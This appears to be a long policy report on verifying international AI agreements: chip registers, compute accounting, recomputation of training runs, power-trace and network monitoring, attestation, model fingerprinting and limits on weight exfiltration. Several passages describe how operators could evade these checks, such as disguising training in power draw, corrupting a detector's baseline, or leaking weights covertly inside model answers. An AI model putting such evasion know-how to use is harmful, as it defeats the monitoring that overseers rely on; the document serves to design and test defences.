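Hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry, the armed forces and research has a use for plutonium, but many kinds of businesses use AI chips, for example to recommend videos, translate documents and help design drugs. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Roughly half of Meta's chips were running its advertising and content feeds that summer. Possessing AI chips is therefore not in itself a sign of a violation, and an inspectorate would have to visit businesses with no interest in building powerful AI.

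A chip can also serve someone on another continent. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that might be running services for an American company or for an intermediary with ties to China. American export rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent such chips abroad. Location checks would correctly show that the chip had never moved. This is a good argument against relying on location alone, though inspectors can't examine what a chip is doing until they know where it is.

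Chips have no radiation signature, and they leave nothing like the uranium dust of an enrichment plant. An empty server hall contains only cables and cooling pipes that could belong to any data centre. If inspectors arrive after the chips are gone, they have to rely on documents, witnesses and perhaps electricity records.

The short life of AI chips helps inspectors. Epoch AI puts it at three to six years typically, whereas plutonium-239, the isotope preferred for bombs, has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Owners retire old chips because new ones do more work for the same electricity. But better algorithms and data let developers get more out of the same amount of computing, so a commercially obsolete chip could still be useful to a secret project willing to pay for the electricity.

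### Chips sold before any register

Any inventory of AI chips would have to start with the millions that companies sold before anyone was keeping one. Manufacturers' sales records would identify the first buyers, but the chips may since have passed through resellers, bankrupt companies and countries that never asked for a declaration. Even large lawful stocks can be hard to follow. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in Hong Kong in November, awaiting Beijing's approval to enter mainland China.

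Scher and colleagues would look for old chips with mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, intelligence, power data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Owners who use their chips openly have good reason to report them, since an undeclared data centre would be difficult to insure, repair or sell. That incentive doesn't apply to buyers who used smugglers, who hold the chips that matter most. Inspectors could subtract declared chips from total sales to get an upper limit on the number these buyers hold, but the result would be off by hundreds of thousands of chips if they had to rely on outside estimates of sales.

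The uncertainty about older chips should shrink as they wear out, unlike the uncertainty about the 2.4 tonnes of plutonium missing from the American accounts. If a complete register began in January 2027, most chips sold earlier would be out of service by about 2033. Until then, inspectors could not rule out a hidden cluster of older chips, and any that a government had stored unused could last longer.

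## Checking training runs and other uses of chips

With a complete register of AI chips, inspectors would know where every chip was, but not what it had been doing. The same servers can run a model for customers one week and train a forbidden model the next, and they look the same after either use. Inspectors therefore need evidence about the computation itself.

### How much compute a run takes

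Developers estimate the compute for a training run from the number of weights in the model (*N*, also called parameters) and the number of tokens in the training data (*D*). A token is a word or part of a word. The standard formula is

*C ≈ 6 × N × D*

Passing one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight.

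Training a model with 10^12 (a trillion) weights on 2 × 10^13 tokens of data needs about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 sixteen-bit operations per second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Each chip then contributes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, and finishing the run in that time needs about 35,000 chips.

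An inventory of 10 million chips that was 99% complete would miss 100,000, enough to finish this run in 35 days. To rule out a hidden run of this size by counting alone, inspectors would have to account for about 99.7% of the chips. Even then, the operator of a declared data centre could train the model on chips that inspectors had counted.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) compares the compute thresholds in several laws and proposals. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the lowest thresholds. A cluster of 35,000 chips would quickly reach most of the thresholds compared.

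| Rule | Threshold | Time for 35,000 chips to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty: ban on larger fine-tuning runs | 10^23 FLOP | 2 hours |
| Draft treaty: ban on larger training runs | 10^24 FLOP | 20 hours |
| EU AI Act: safety evaluations | 10^25 FLOP | 8 days |
| California's SB 53: transparency and incident reports | 10^26 FLOP | 83 days |

Monthly inspections, which the IAEA aims for with plutonium, could reveal a banned run on this cluster but would usually come too late to stop it. Inspectors would need new records from the data centre at least daily.

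### What inspectors would have to confirm

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the problem into four claims: the developer did the work it declared, that work obeyed the rules, the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and there are no large undeclared data centres or scattered collections of chips. A cheat will exploit whichever claim the inspectors are worst at checking, so strong evidence for three of them is worth little if the evidence for the fourth is weak.

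Chip tracking addresses the claim about undeclared data centres. The rest of the verification chain deals with what happens inside the declared ones.

### Declaring, committing and recomputing

A developer would first declare the model's design, training code, data, hardware and expected amount of compute for the run. During the run, it would save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights and the other values that the next step of training depends on.

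The developer would then commit to these records without handing them over. It would compute a hash of each file, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single digit of the file, and give inspectors the hashes as the run proceeds. Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the file's contents. If the developer later produces a file that does not match its hash, the inspectors will know that it has changed something.

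Once inspectors have the hashes, they pick stretches of the run at random. For each stretch, they rerun the training from the opening checkpoint with the declared code and data, and check whether they get the closing checkpoint. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for customers who pay someone else to train a model, follows the same order. It fixes the task publicly, has the provider commit to the whole history of the run, and only then selects the parts to audit. A provider who knew the selection in advance could do only those parts honestly.

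Inspectors can't check a training run by repeating all of it and comparing the final weights, because two honest runs that start from different random weights end with different, equally valid ones (*SciCheck*, 2026). But repeating a few steps from the same checkpoint, with the same data in the same order, gives the same result except for small rounding differences.

Sampling reduces the computation needed to check a training run. Suppose the developer of the trillion-weight model saves 10,000 checkpoints, about one every 14 minutes, and has falsified 1% of the stretches between them. Recomputing 228 stretches gives a 90% chance of including at least one falsified stretch, by the formula the IAEA uses for cans of plutonium. This takes 2.3% of the original compute, or about 800 chips for 100 days. The developer also has to store the checkpoints, and at two bytes per weight the weights alone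 would fill 20 petabytes (20 million gigabytes).

Even a 1% falsification of this run amounts to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the draft treaty would allow for an entire model. To detect a 0.1% falsification with the same confidence, inspectors would have to recompute about a fifth of the run.

A developer might also try to fabricate a plausible history for a run that never took place, or join records from different runs, which would leave errors only where the records meet. Baker and colleagues recommend checking that the starting weights and the order of the data were truly random, because this randomness makes a convincing fake much harder to construct. They also recommend running tests that need little computation on every segment of the run and more demanding tests on a sample. They acknowledge that researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments and that new attacks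 may emerge.

### Why honest results may not match

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. An AI chip splits each large sum among many small processors, and the order in which they finish can vary. *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that these discrepancies can build up over a training run, so even a correct recomputation may not match the original exactly.

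*ReplayAudit* (2026) points out that if inspectors accept results that nearly match the developer's, the developer could cheat by making many small changes, each within the tolerance, that add up to a different model. It therefore requires results that are identical down to the last bit. Its method achieved this for fine-tuning when the inspectors' hardware and software matched the developer's.

Gensyn, a company that develops distributed computing for AI, went further in *OPEN-1B* (2026). Its engineers fixed the order of every operation whose order normally varies, including the communication between machines. The company also released all the data, code and checkpoints, so anyone can replay any step of the run on a single ordinary machine, even one of a different type, and get exactly the published result. This is the best demonstration so far that training can be made fully checkable.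 But the model has only about a billion weights, a thousandth of the number in the example, and a developer of military or commercial models would not publish everything.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that inference outputs from Nvidia hardware can be reproduced exactly and at full speed if the software avoids one class of operations and the operator records details such as the chip type, the software versions and how many requests the chip handled together. Because these details affect rounding, an inspector can also use the outputs to detect false statements about some of them.

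### Accounting for all the chip time

Recomputation can prove that a declared run took place, but it reveals nothing about a second run on the same chips. To exclude one, inspectors need something like a material balance for computation:

*unexplained time = available chip time − declared work − idle time*

The example cluster provides 3.5 million chip-days in 100 days. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, the remaining 175,000 are enough for about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or six times the draft treaty's limit for a training run. A 5% error would be far too large in a plutonium plant, but inspectors would struggle to do even that well in a data centre, because chips that seem busy may be doing very different amounts of work. Baker and colleagues estimate that programs use anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of a chip's maximum speed.

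Electricity is an obvious thing to measure because every operation uses energy and inspectors can put a meter on the cable, outside the operator's control. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation a perfect meter would miss. Measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips showed that, in the worst case, the meter could not exclude hidden work equal to 116% of everything the machine could have done in its declared number format. The figure is so high because the energy per operation depends on the kind of arithmetic and on settings the operator controls.

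That result is an upper limit because it assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat at once, but a schedule the researchers designed to match the expected energy use still hid at least 41%. When they gave inspectors more powers, such as the right to rerun the declared work under the observed conditions, the limit fell to 5.9%. If the same percentage held for 35,000 H100s, a cheat could hide up to 1.8 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is above the European threshold. Power meters are therefore useful alongside recomputation, but they are a poor replacement for it.

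Inspectors can also look at how a building's electricity use varies over time. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again, roughly once a second. The building's power draw rises and falls with this cycle, whereas inference has no such regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that looks for the cycle even when its pace drifts. It found at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Over a full day, it caught at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise tested. In small experiments, runs with that disguise needed roughly two to four times as much compute for the same result.

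All the power traces in that study were simulated, so a real data centre may be harder to monitor. The detector also responds to any non-training work with a similar rhythm.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded more than 23 hours of activity. Earlier detectors had learned from labelled examples of training, and their success rate fell as low as 43% when training was disguised in a way those examples did not include. Kimpson's detector learned only what permitted work looked like and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

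At that rate, probes on 35,000 chips would raise about 95,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore most of them, because a large run would set off thousands of probes at once, but they would then miss small runs. A more serious weakness is that the operator could corrupt the recording of permitted work that the detector learns from. The detector can then overlook hidden training while appearing to work normally. Kimpson suggests testing the detector regularly on known training, which exposes some but not all of these failures.

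### A data centre that both sides trust

Recomputation needs a site both sides trust, because the developer won't send its weights and code to a rival's computers and the rival won't believe results from the developer's. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together. The developer would bring in encrypted files, which inspectors would compare with the earlier hashes. The computers would then recompute the selected stretches, run any agreed tests on the model, and report only whether the checks passed.

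Baker and colleagues divide responsibility for such a site between the two sides. The inspecting side supplies and secures the equipment so that it can trust the results. The developer's side guards against leaks by controlling what leaves the building, including signals through cables or radio waves and any storage devices that staff might carry out.

Choosing the chips is difficult because exact recomputation is easiest on the same model of chip that did the original work. A data centre that checked Chinese training runs might therefore need Huawei chips, which American inspectors could suspect of containing hidden functions. Gensyn's method would help because it works across different types of hardware. For runs that can't use it, Baker and colleagues suggest converting the developer's code to run on the inspectors' own chips, or checking the suspect chips' behaviour against independent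 models and physical measurements.

A match between the original and the recomputation shows only that the declaration was true. Whether the model is acceptable depends on the rule. Checking a FLOP limit takes little more than arithmetic, but checking a ban on models with dangerous capabilities requires tests that can reliably detect those capabilities, and Baker and colleagues consider existing tests limited.

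### Monitoring the network

A hidden training run is of little use if the finished model can never leave the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device would hash all the traffic and give the hashes to inspectors, who could later select some and require the operator to produce the original data for checking in a trusted facility. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there was.

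The device would also remove places where an operator might hide messages, such as unused parts of data packets and slight variations in their timing. Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive glass splitters copy the light in the optical fibres, so the operator can check that only hashes go to the inspectors.

Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would work only if inspectors made sure that no other cable, and no person with a hard disk, could carry data out. It would keep the results of a hidden run from being taken out, but it would not prevent the run.

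Taps inside the data centre, on the connections between chips, would give much more direct evidence of what the chips were computing. But manufacturers often build these connections into the same package as the chip, so Baker and colleagues expect the most thorough taps to require redesigned hardware.

A cruder method is to limit bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry per second. If inspectors restricted the links between groups of chips, the groups could still serve customers but could not easily train one large model together, because chips exchange huge amounts of data during ordinary training, while a chatbot's answers contain very little. Sending an update for every weight in a trillion-weight model, at two bytes each, would take 40 seconds over a standard data-centre link of 400 gigabits per second, but nearly two days at 100 megabits per second, a typical speed for a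 home connection. The method works well against standard training but less well against newer training methods that exchange data much less often. Rahman considers limits on the internet connections of suspected sites largely ineffective, partly because fast connections are so common.

### Chips that report on themselves

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about the software it is running. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot checks that its basic software is an approved version. That software can then record which code and data the chip used to produce a model, and sign the record with a secret key. Inspectors could in principle use these signed records to verify every declared run without repeating any of the computation.

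Some of this technology is already in use. Nvidia and other chip designers offer "confidential computing", which encrypts data so that only an agreed program can read it. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic to run safety tests in private. The certificates for training are less advanced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates proof-of-training records, and special processors that would guard a chip inside a tamper-proof case, as needing more research and development.

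The party under inspection owns the chip, and as with location checks, anyone who extracts the chip's key can forge its attestations. Baker and colleagues note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of these security features in 2024. Engineers often can't fix hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. This makes attestation more suitable for friendly countries or domestic regulation than for agreements between rivals.

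### Six layers

Because each of these methods has weaknesses, Baker and colleagues propose combining them in six layers. A complete layer could in principle verify all four claims by itself.

| Layer | What it relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of the chips' own work | Inspectors may not trust the supplier, and flaws are hard to repair |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
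| Analogue sensors | Physical measurements such as power use, compared with recomputed work | Imprecise, and requires trusted data centres |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who choose to report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agents, intercepted communications and hacking | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

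If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of missing a violation, and they failed independently, the chance of all six missing it would be under 2%. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but some could fail together. Network taps and sensors may both need the trusted data centre to analyse their results, and a government that can intimidate potential whistleblowers can also coach interviewees. If the two layers in each pair always failed together, the chance of missing the violation would rise to about 6%. That would still be a strong deterrent if 50% per layer is realistic, but nobody has tested the full layers well enough to know.

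The layers that depend on people could start almost immediately. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models, so a secret project of similar size would have many potential informants. Baker and colleagues warn that the number of people involved could fall as AI takes over more of the engineering. They expect that developers could still get around the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress.

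In July 2025, Harack and colleagues similarly judged that rules on data-centre computation were unverifiable at the time but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. Their confidence rests mainly on equipment outside the chip, which engineers could design and install much sooner than a new generation of chips. They also made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that algorithms would improve rapidly and that militaries would want to keep their uses of AI secret. They acknowledge that the forecast depends on political will. Even if governments had started at once, the five years would not end until 2030.

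*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, reports that in July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI research. Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system with network taps on one rack of H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, has equipped racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team that tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes both its failures and its successes. Amodo has a commercial interest in the field, and a rack holds far fewer than 35,000 chips, but the proposals have lacked this kind of adversarial testing.

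The political groundwork has also advanced a little. In November 2026 Shih and colleagues, a team of American, Chinese and other researchers, described three complementary approaches to verification, which they called oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by their names, the first relies on people examining an organisation, the second on technical evidence about particular claims, and the third on monitoring equipment in data centres. Shih and colleagues caution that some mechanisms are more developed than others, and that mutually acceptable arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with officials and companies. They also want the United States and China to trust the research that produces the tools. That trust matters because neither country is likely to install equipment that the other designed alone.

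### Compute thresholds and the significant quantity

A FLOP threshold resembles the IAEA's figure of 8 kg for plutonium. Both turn a vague danger into a number that inspectors can plan around, and both largely leave smaller amounts alone. But the FLOP number is less settled. Critics of the plutonium figure want to cut it eightfold, while the training thresholds in current laws and proposals differ by a factor of 100, from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. A former American reporting rule set its threshold at 10^26 for most models and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences, which implies that the dangerous amount also depends on the data.

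A given bomb design needs as much plutonium today as it did in 1945, but the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year as researchers find better algorithms. Rahman uses a threefold annual improvement for the early, most expensive stage of training, a rate that comes from a 2024 study. After *t* years, a run that once needed *C₀* needs only

*C = C₀ ÷ 3^t*

In two years, training the model that took 35,000 chips for 100 days would take about 3,900 chips for the same time. The computing power needed would fall below the European threshold after a little over two years and below the draft treaty's after about four and a half. After five years, the time Harack and colleagues allow for building a verification system, 144 chips would be enough. Hardware is also improving, with computing power per dollar growing by about 37% a year. Together, the two trends cut the cost of the same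 capability about 17-fold in two years.

A fixed threshold would gradually stop serving its purpose. Negotiators could lower it each year to keep pace, but inspectors would then have to monitor more and more universities and small companies.

Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can keep a particular capability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the capability spreads. On this view, a threshold needs to hold for only a few years and should apply to whichever models are most advanced at the time.

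Scher and colleagues would try to slow the erosion by restricting research as well as training. Rahman models a version of their treaty in which algorithms still improve by 50% a year. The figure of 35,000 chips would then fall to about 15,600 after two years, and the compute needed to train the model would stay above the 10^24 limit for almost 12 years. The limits would stay effective for much longer, but inspectors would also have to verify the restrictions on research, even though a few people can develop an algorithm with little equipment.

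A treaty would also have to define how to count the calculations in a training run. Chips can do arithmetic with numbers of different lengths, and they sometimes repeat calculations to save memory. Unless the treaty specifies whether a short-number operation counts the same as a long one, and whether repeats count at all, two honest governments could report very different totals for the same run.

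### Runs that are split up or hard to classify

A training run can be split across several sites. Rahman's simulations indicate that a determined developer could exceed any existing or proposed threshold this way, using clusters too small to require registration under any proposed rule. The largest published run of this type used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the projected sizes, so the upper end of the projections is uncertain. Splitting is also inefficient, so the developer needs more chips in total, which is why Rahman regards chip tracking as one of the best countermeasures. A register covering most of the world's chips would make it hard to gather that many unnoticed, wherever they are kept. Rahman would add whistleblower programmes, short-notice inspections, and registration limits based on memory as well as computing power.

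Reinforcement learning makes it harder to say what should count as training. The model produces many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the compute.

Suppose that the trillion-weight model generates 10^13 tokens of attempts, at two operations per weight for each token, and the developer trains it on the best tenth. The attempts take 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the training takes 6 × 10^24. This work would fall below a limit of 10^25 FLOP if the rule counted only the training, but would be well over it, at 2.6 × 10^25, if the rule also counted the attempts. Counting both is better for an agreement that aims to limit capabilities, but inspectors would have to establish which of a company's outputs went into training and which went only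 to customers.

Recomputation also becomes harder. Putting the training data in a random order is one of the main defences against forged records, but this is impossible when the model generates the data as it learns. Baker and colleagues suggest instead checking how the model produced the data. The 2026 work on exact inference makes this more practical, since inspectors can select some of the attempts and confirm that the declared version of the model generated them.

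Inference can also replace some training, as it does in reasoning models, so a limit on training alone would leave developers another way to improve performance. Baker and colleagues would therefore have inspectors account for all large-scale use of AI chips, including inference and scientific simulations, and recompute samples of each kind of use. They expect the cost of storing the necessary records to be small. But the records would include customers' questions and the model's answers, so the verification system would hold sensitive data about people uninvolved in the agreement.

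## Tracking model weights

A training run produces a file of weights, and the chips can then be used for other work. Inspectors who had checked the whole run would still need to track the file. That is harder than tracking the chips, because a copy of the file is as useful as the original.

### Copying leaves nothing missing

Take again a model with 10^12 (a trillion) weights. At one byte each they fill a terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Over a link that carries one gigabit (10^9 bits) per second, copying them takes

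*8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^9 = 8,000 seconds*

or a little over two hours. A thief may not even need the link, since a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte.

Inspectors can't detect that someone has copied a model's weights by drawing up a material balance. If the data centre began the day with one file, received none, reported no removals and still has one file, nothing is unaccounted for. Stealing plutonium leaves a shortage that a later measurement might reveal, but copying weights leaves at most a burst of network traffic or a log entry. If nobody recorded those at the time, inspectors can't reconstruct them from the file.

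A government could make four claims about a model's weights, and they differ greatly in how well inspectors could check them.

| Claim | Main evidence | Can inspectors check it? |
|---|---|---|
| This file is the declared model | Hashes and fingerprints | Yes, if they have access to the file |
| This data centre is running it | Repeating some of its answers | Partly; the methods work in tests but not yet against a hostile state |
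| No copy has left | Limits and records of outgoing data | Only at a site they have watched since the weights were made, and not for very slow leaks |
| Every copy has been deleted | Witnessed destruction of known copies | No, unless they have controlled every copy from the start |

### Hashes and fingerprints

The hashes that developers would use to commit to training records also work for finished models. A developer registers the hash of the weights when training ends. An inspector can later compute the hash of a file on a server without seeing the weights, and if the two hashes match, the files are identical.

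But changing a single weight, even by an amount too small to affect any answer, means the hashes no longer match. Developers also change weights for innocent reasons, as when they fine-tune a model or round its weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. An inspector who had only hashes could not tell a rounded copy of a declared model from a new model.

A fingerprint measures how similar two models are. Training starts from random numbers, and fine-tuning after the main run usually changes the weights only slightly. Two models with a common ancestor therefore share a pattern that separately trained models lack. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that compares samples of the weights. On its scale, where 1 is a perfect match, a compressed copy of one small model scored 0.998 against the original, and an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

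In Bin Adil and Aamir's tests, the tool also identified the right parent in all 13 cases and made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. This is a good result, but the test was small enough that the true rate of false matches could still be almost 3%. At that rate, the tool would produce more than 80,000 false matches across the roughly 2.9 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The real rate is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult comparisons, but a match would still be a reason to investigate rather than proof that one model came from another.

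Heavy retraining makes the simplest fingerprints less reliable. In *AttnDiff* (2026), the similarity score from a direct comparison of weights was about 0.998 for a lightly fine-tuned model but about 0.5 for two models trained on another 500 to 700 billion tokens. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) got much better results from the same kind of evidence. A model's internal units have no natural order, so the units of two unrelated models should line up only by chance. The paper's test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the matched units sit in the same positions. It found all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of models, including pairs with one of the heavily retrained models on which the direct comparison had failed. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descended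 from Meta's Llama 2.

Someone who deliberately disguises a model can defeat that test. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that tolerates such changes but no longer gives an exact probability of error. Disguising a model can also make it perform worse. *SELF* (2025) describes a Llama 2 model fine-tuned to hide its origin. The changes badly damaged the model's performance, and the paper's fingerprinting method still identified it.

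These methods need access to the weights. If inspectors can only send a model questions, they could look for telltale preferences in its answers. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports high detection rates and almost no false matches on about 700 suspect models, but the method needs many answers, and a provider could limit the number of questions.

Governments would also have to agree on the method before a dispute began. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in a Huawei model and an Alibaba model. Unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied copying. The group's analysis then disappeared from the internet, according to Bin Adil and Aamir, and no neutral party could repeat it.

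### Registries and running models

A registry would give inspectors a record to compare a model file with. Harack and colleagues suggest recording each model's identifier, its developer, the tests run on it and their results, and the total compute used to make it, including the compute used for any earlier models it was built from. Hugging Face has a rudimentary version in which developers can list a model's parent. This field is optional and nobody checks it, and more than 60% of the models on the site have no parent listed.

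Finding the declared weights file on a server does not prove that the server uses it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic's Claude models in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. If the allegation is true, Moonshot's customers did not notice the substitution.

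Inspectors could catch such a substitution by regenerating some of the answers on a trusted computer. A chatbot chooses each word partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. With the same question, seed and weights, the trusted computer should produce almost exactly the same answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such check could distinguish a model from a coarsely rounded version of itself almost perfectly after 300 tokens.

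Harack and colleagues propose another check. Inspectors would send a chip a random problem that it could solve in about 50 milliseconds only if the declared weights were already in its memory, because loading them from storage would take seconds. If inspectors challenged every declared chip at once, one chip could not solve another's problem. Nobody has yet designed a suitable problem. Chips could also keep a ledger of every model they load, but the ledger would depend on the same vulnerable keys as other forms of attestation.

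### Limits on outgoing data

A data centre that serves customers has to send data out, so inspectors can't seal it. But inspectors can exploit the difference in size between a chatbot's answers and its weights. Rinberg and colleagues consider an attacker who has taken over the servers and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. If the data centre sends out a terabyte a day, the attacker could in theory copy out a one-terabyte model in about a day.

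The owner can repeat the answers on a separate, trusted machine and look for deviations. In tests on one model with 30 billion weights, this limited the hidden information to less than 0.5% of the traffic. For the terabyte model, the theft would then take at least

*1,000 GB ÷ (0.005 × 1,000 GB per day) = 200 days*

By then the owner might have found the intruder, or the model might be out of date.

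Honest answers sometimes differ slightly when repeated, because of the same rounding effects that complicate checking training runs, and an attacker can hide a slow leak among these differences. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a monitor that adds up weak evidence over many answers while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%. The monitor caught every simulated leak by an attacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. When the attacker knew the seed and leaked slowly, it caught almost no leaks within 250 answers on two of the four models.

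The undetected leaks carried at most a few hundredths of a bit per token. If a token takes up about four bytes of text, a data centre sending a terabyte a day produces 2.5 × 10^11 tokens. At 0.03 bits per token, the terabyte model would take about three years to leak. That rate is slow enough to protect most of a large model's commercial value but, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out, not a small secret.

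Both studies assume that the owner is honest and the server is compromised. Under an arms-control agreement, the owner might make the forbidden copy and would be unlikely to report it. Inspectors would therefore need their own checks on everything that leaves the site, such as the proposed device that hashes all traffic. These checks would have to start when the developer created the weights, because inspectors who arrived a week later could not rule out a copy made in the first week.

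Scher and Thiergart consider strong security of this kind a promising basis for monitoring how a model is used. To monitor all its uses, inspectors must know where every copy is, which is much simpler if the weights have never left one data centre.

### Why deletion is so hard to prove

Inspectors can confirm the destruction of a copy of the weights they know about. For example, they could fill a disk with their own random data and then retrieve all of it. If they got everything back, the disk would have no room left for the weights. But the owner may still have another copy elsewhere, which this test would not detect.

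Deleting a file of model weights leaves every other copy intact, whereas destroying 8 kg of plutonium reduces the world's stock by 8 kg, wherever the rest is. There is also no total count of copies from which to subtract the deleted one. Interviews and whistleblowers might expose a hidden backup, but only if someone who knew about it was willing to talk.

A convincing proof that nobody has made other copies of a model would have to begin before the model existed. Harack and colleagues outline a scheme in which each side encrypts a new model with its own key, and the two sides then load it into a device at a secure facility that both have checked. In principle, the inspecting side could later make every encrypted copy useless by destroying its key, without having to trust the developer. The scheme fails if anyone has kept an unencrypted copy, and it can't help with existing models. Harack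 and colleagues also describe the hardware for running such a model as highly speculative.

Even if a developer really deletes a model's weights, this might only delay them, because they can train a similar model again if they still have the data, code and chips. RAND, an American research organisation, notes that weights can be gathered in one place and secured, whereas the techniques used to produce them are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

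### Security against theft

A government's honest declaration of where its model weights are can still be wrong if a thief has copied them without its knowledge. Other parties to an agreement would therefore care how well each developer protects its models.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) examines 38 ways an attacker might steal weights and sets out the usual scale for rating defenses against theft. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, and SL2 most professional hackers looking for easy targets. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. SL4 is meant to withstand most routine operations by the most capable states, and SL5 most of those states' top-priority operations.

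Leading developers appear to be well below the top of this scale. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, but stresses that no company had said so publicly. If the estimate is still roughly right, a major intelligence agency that made the effort could probably steal the weights of most leading models. Work on SL5, the highest level, is at an early stage. The first version of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out only in May.

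In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small number of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too capable at hacking for general release. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reached the model the same day by using access that Anthropic had given a contractor. There is no report that anyone took the model's weights.

Better security would make it easier to believe that no copy of the weights has left a site, but it would also complicate inspection. A site built to SL5 should keep out agents of rival governments, and under a US-Chinese agreement those governments would send the inspectors.

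### Published weights

Many developers publish their weights, for commercial reasons or to help researchers. Anyone can then download a copy, and these copies cannot be recalled. Fingerprints would help inspectors recognise a descendant of a published model if they found one, but inspectors still would not know how many others exist.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI has no counterpart to plutonium, partly because companies profit from making their models widely available. They add that if published models are nearly as good as the best private ones, states can meet most of their military and commercial needs without the private models. This is a strong objection to any treaty that tries to inventory all models. An agreement could still require inspectors to test a model before its developer publishes it, since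 refusing permission afterwards would have no effect.

### Distillation

A rival can also acquire part of a model's ability without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its outputs. Companies routinely use this method, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes a verification problem when someone distills a model that an agreement is meant to contain.

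In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, the company had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

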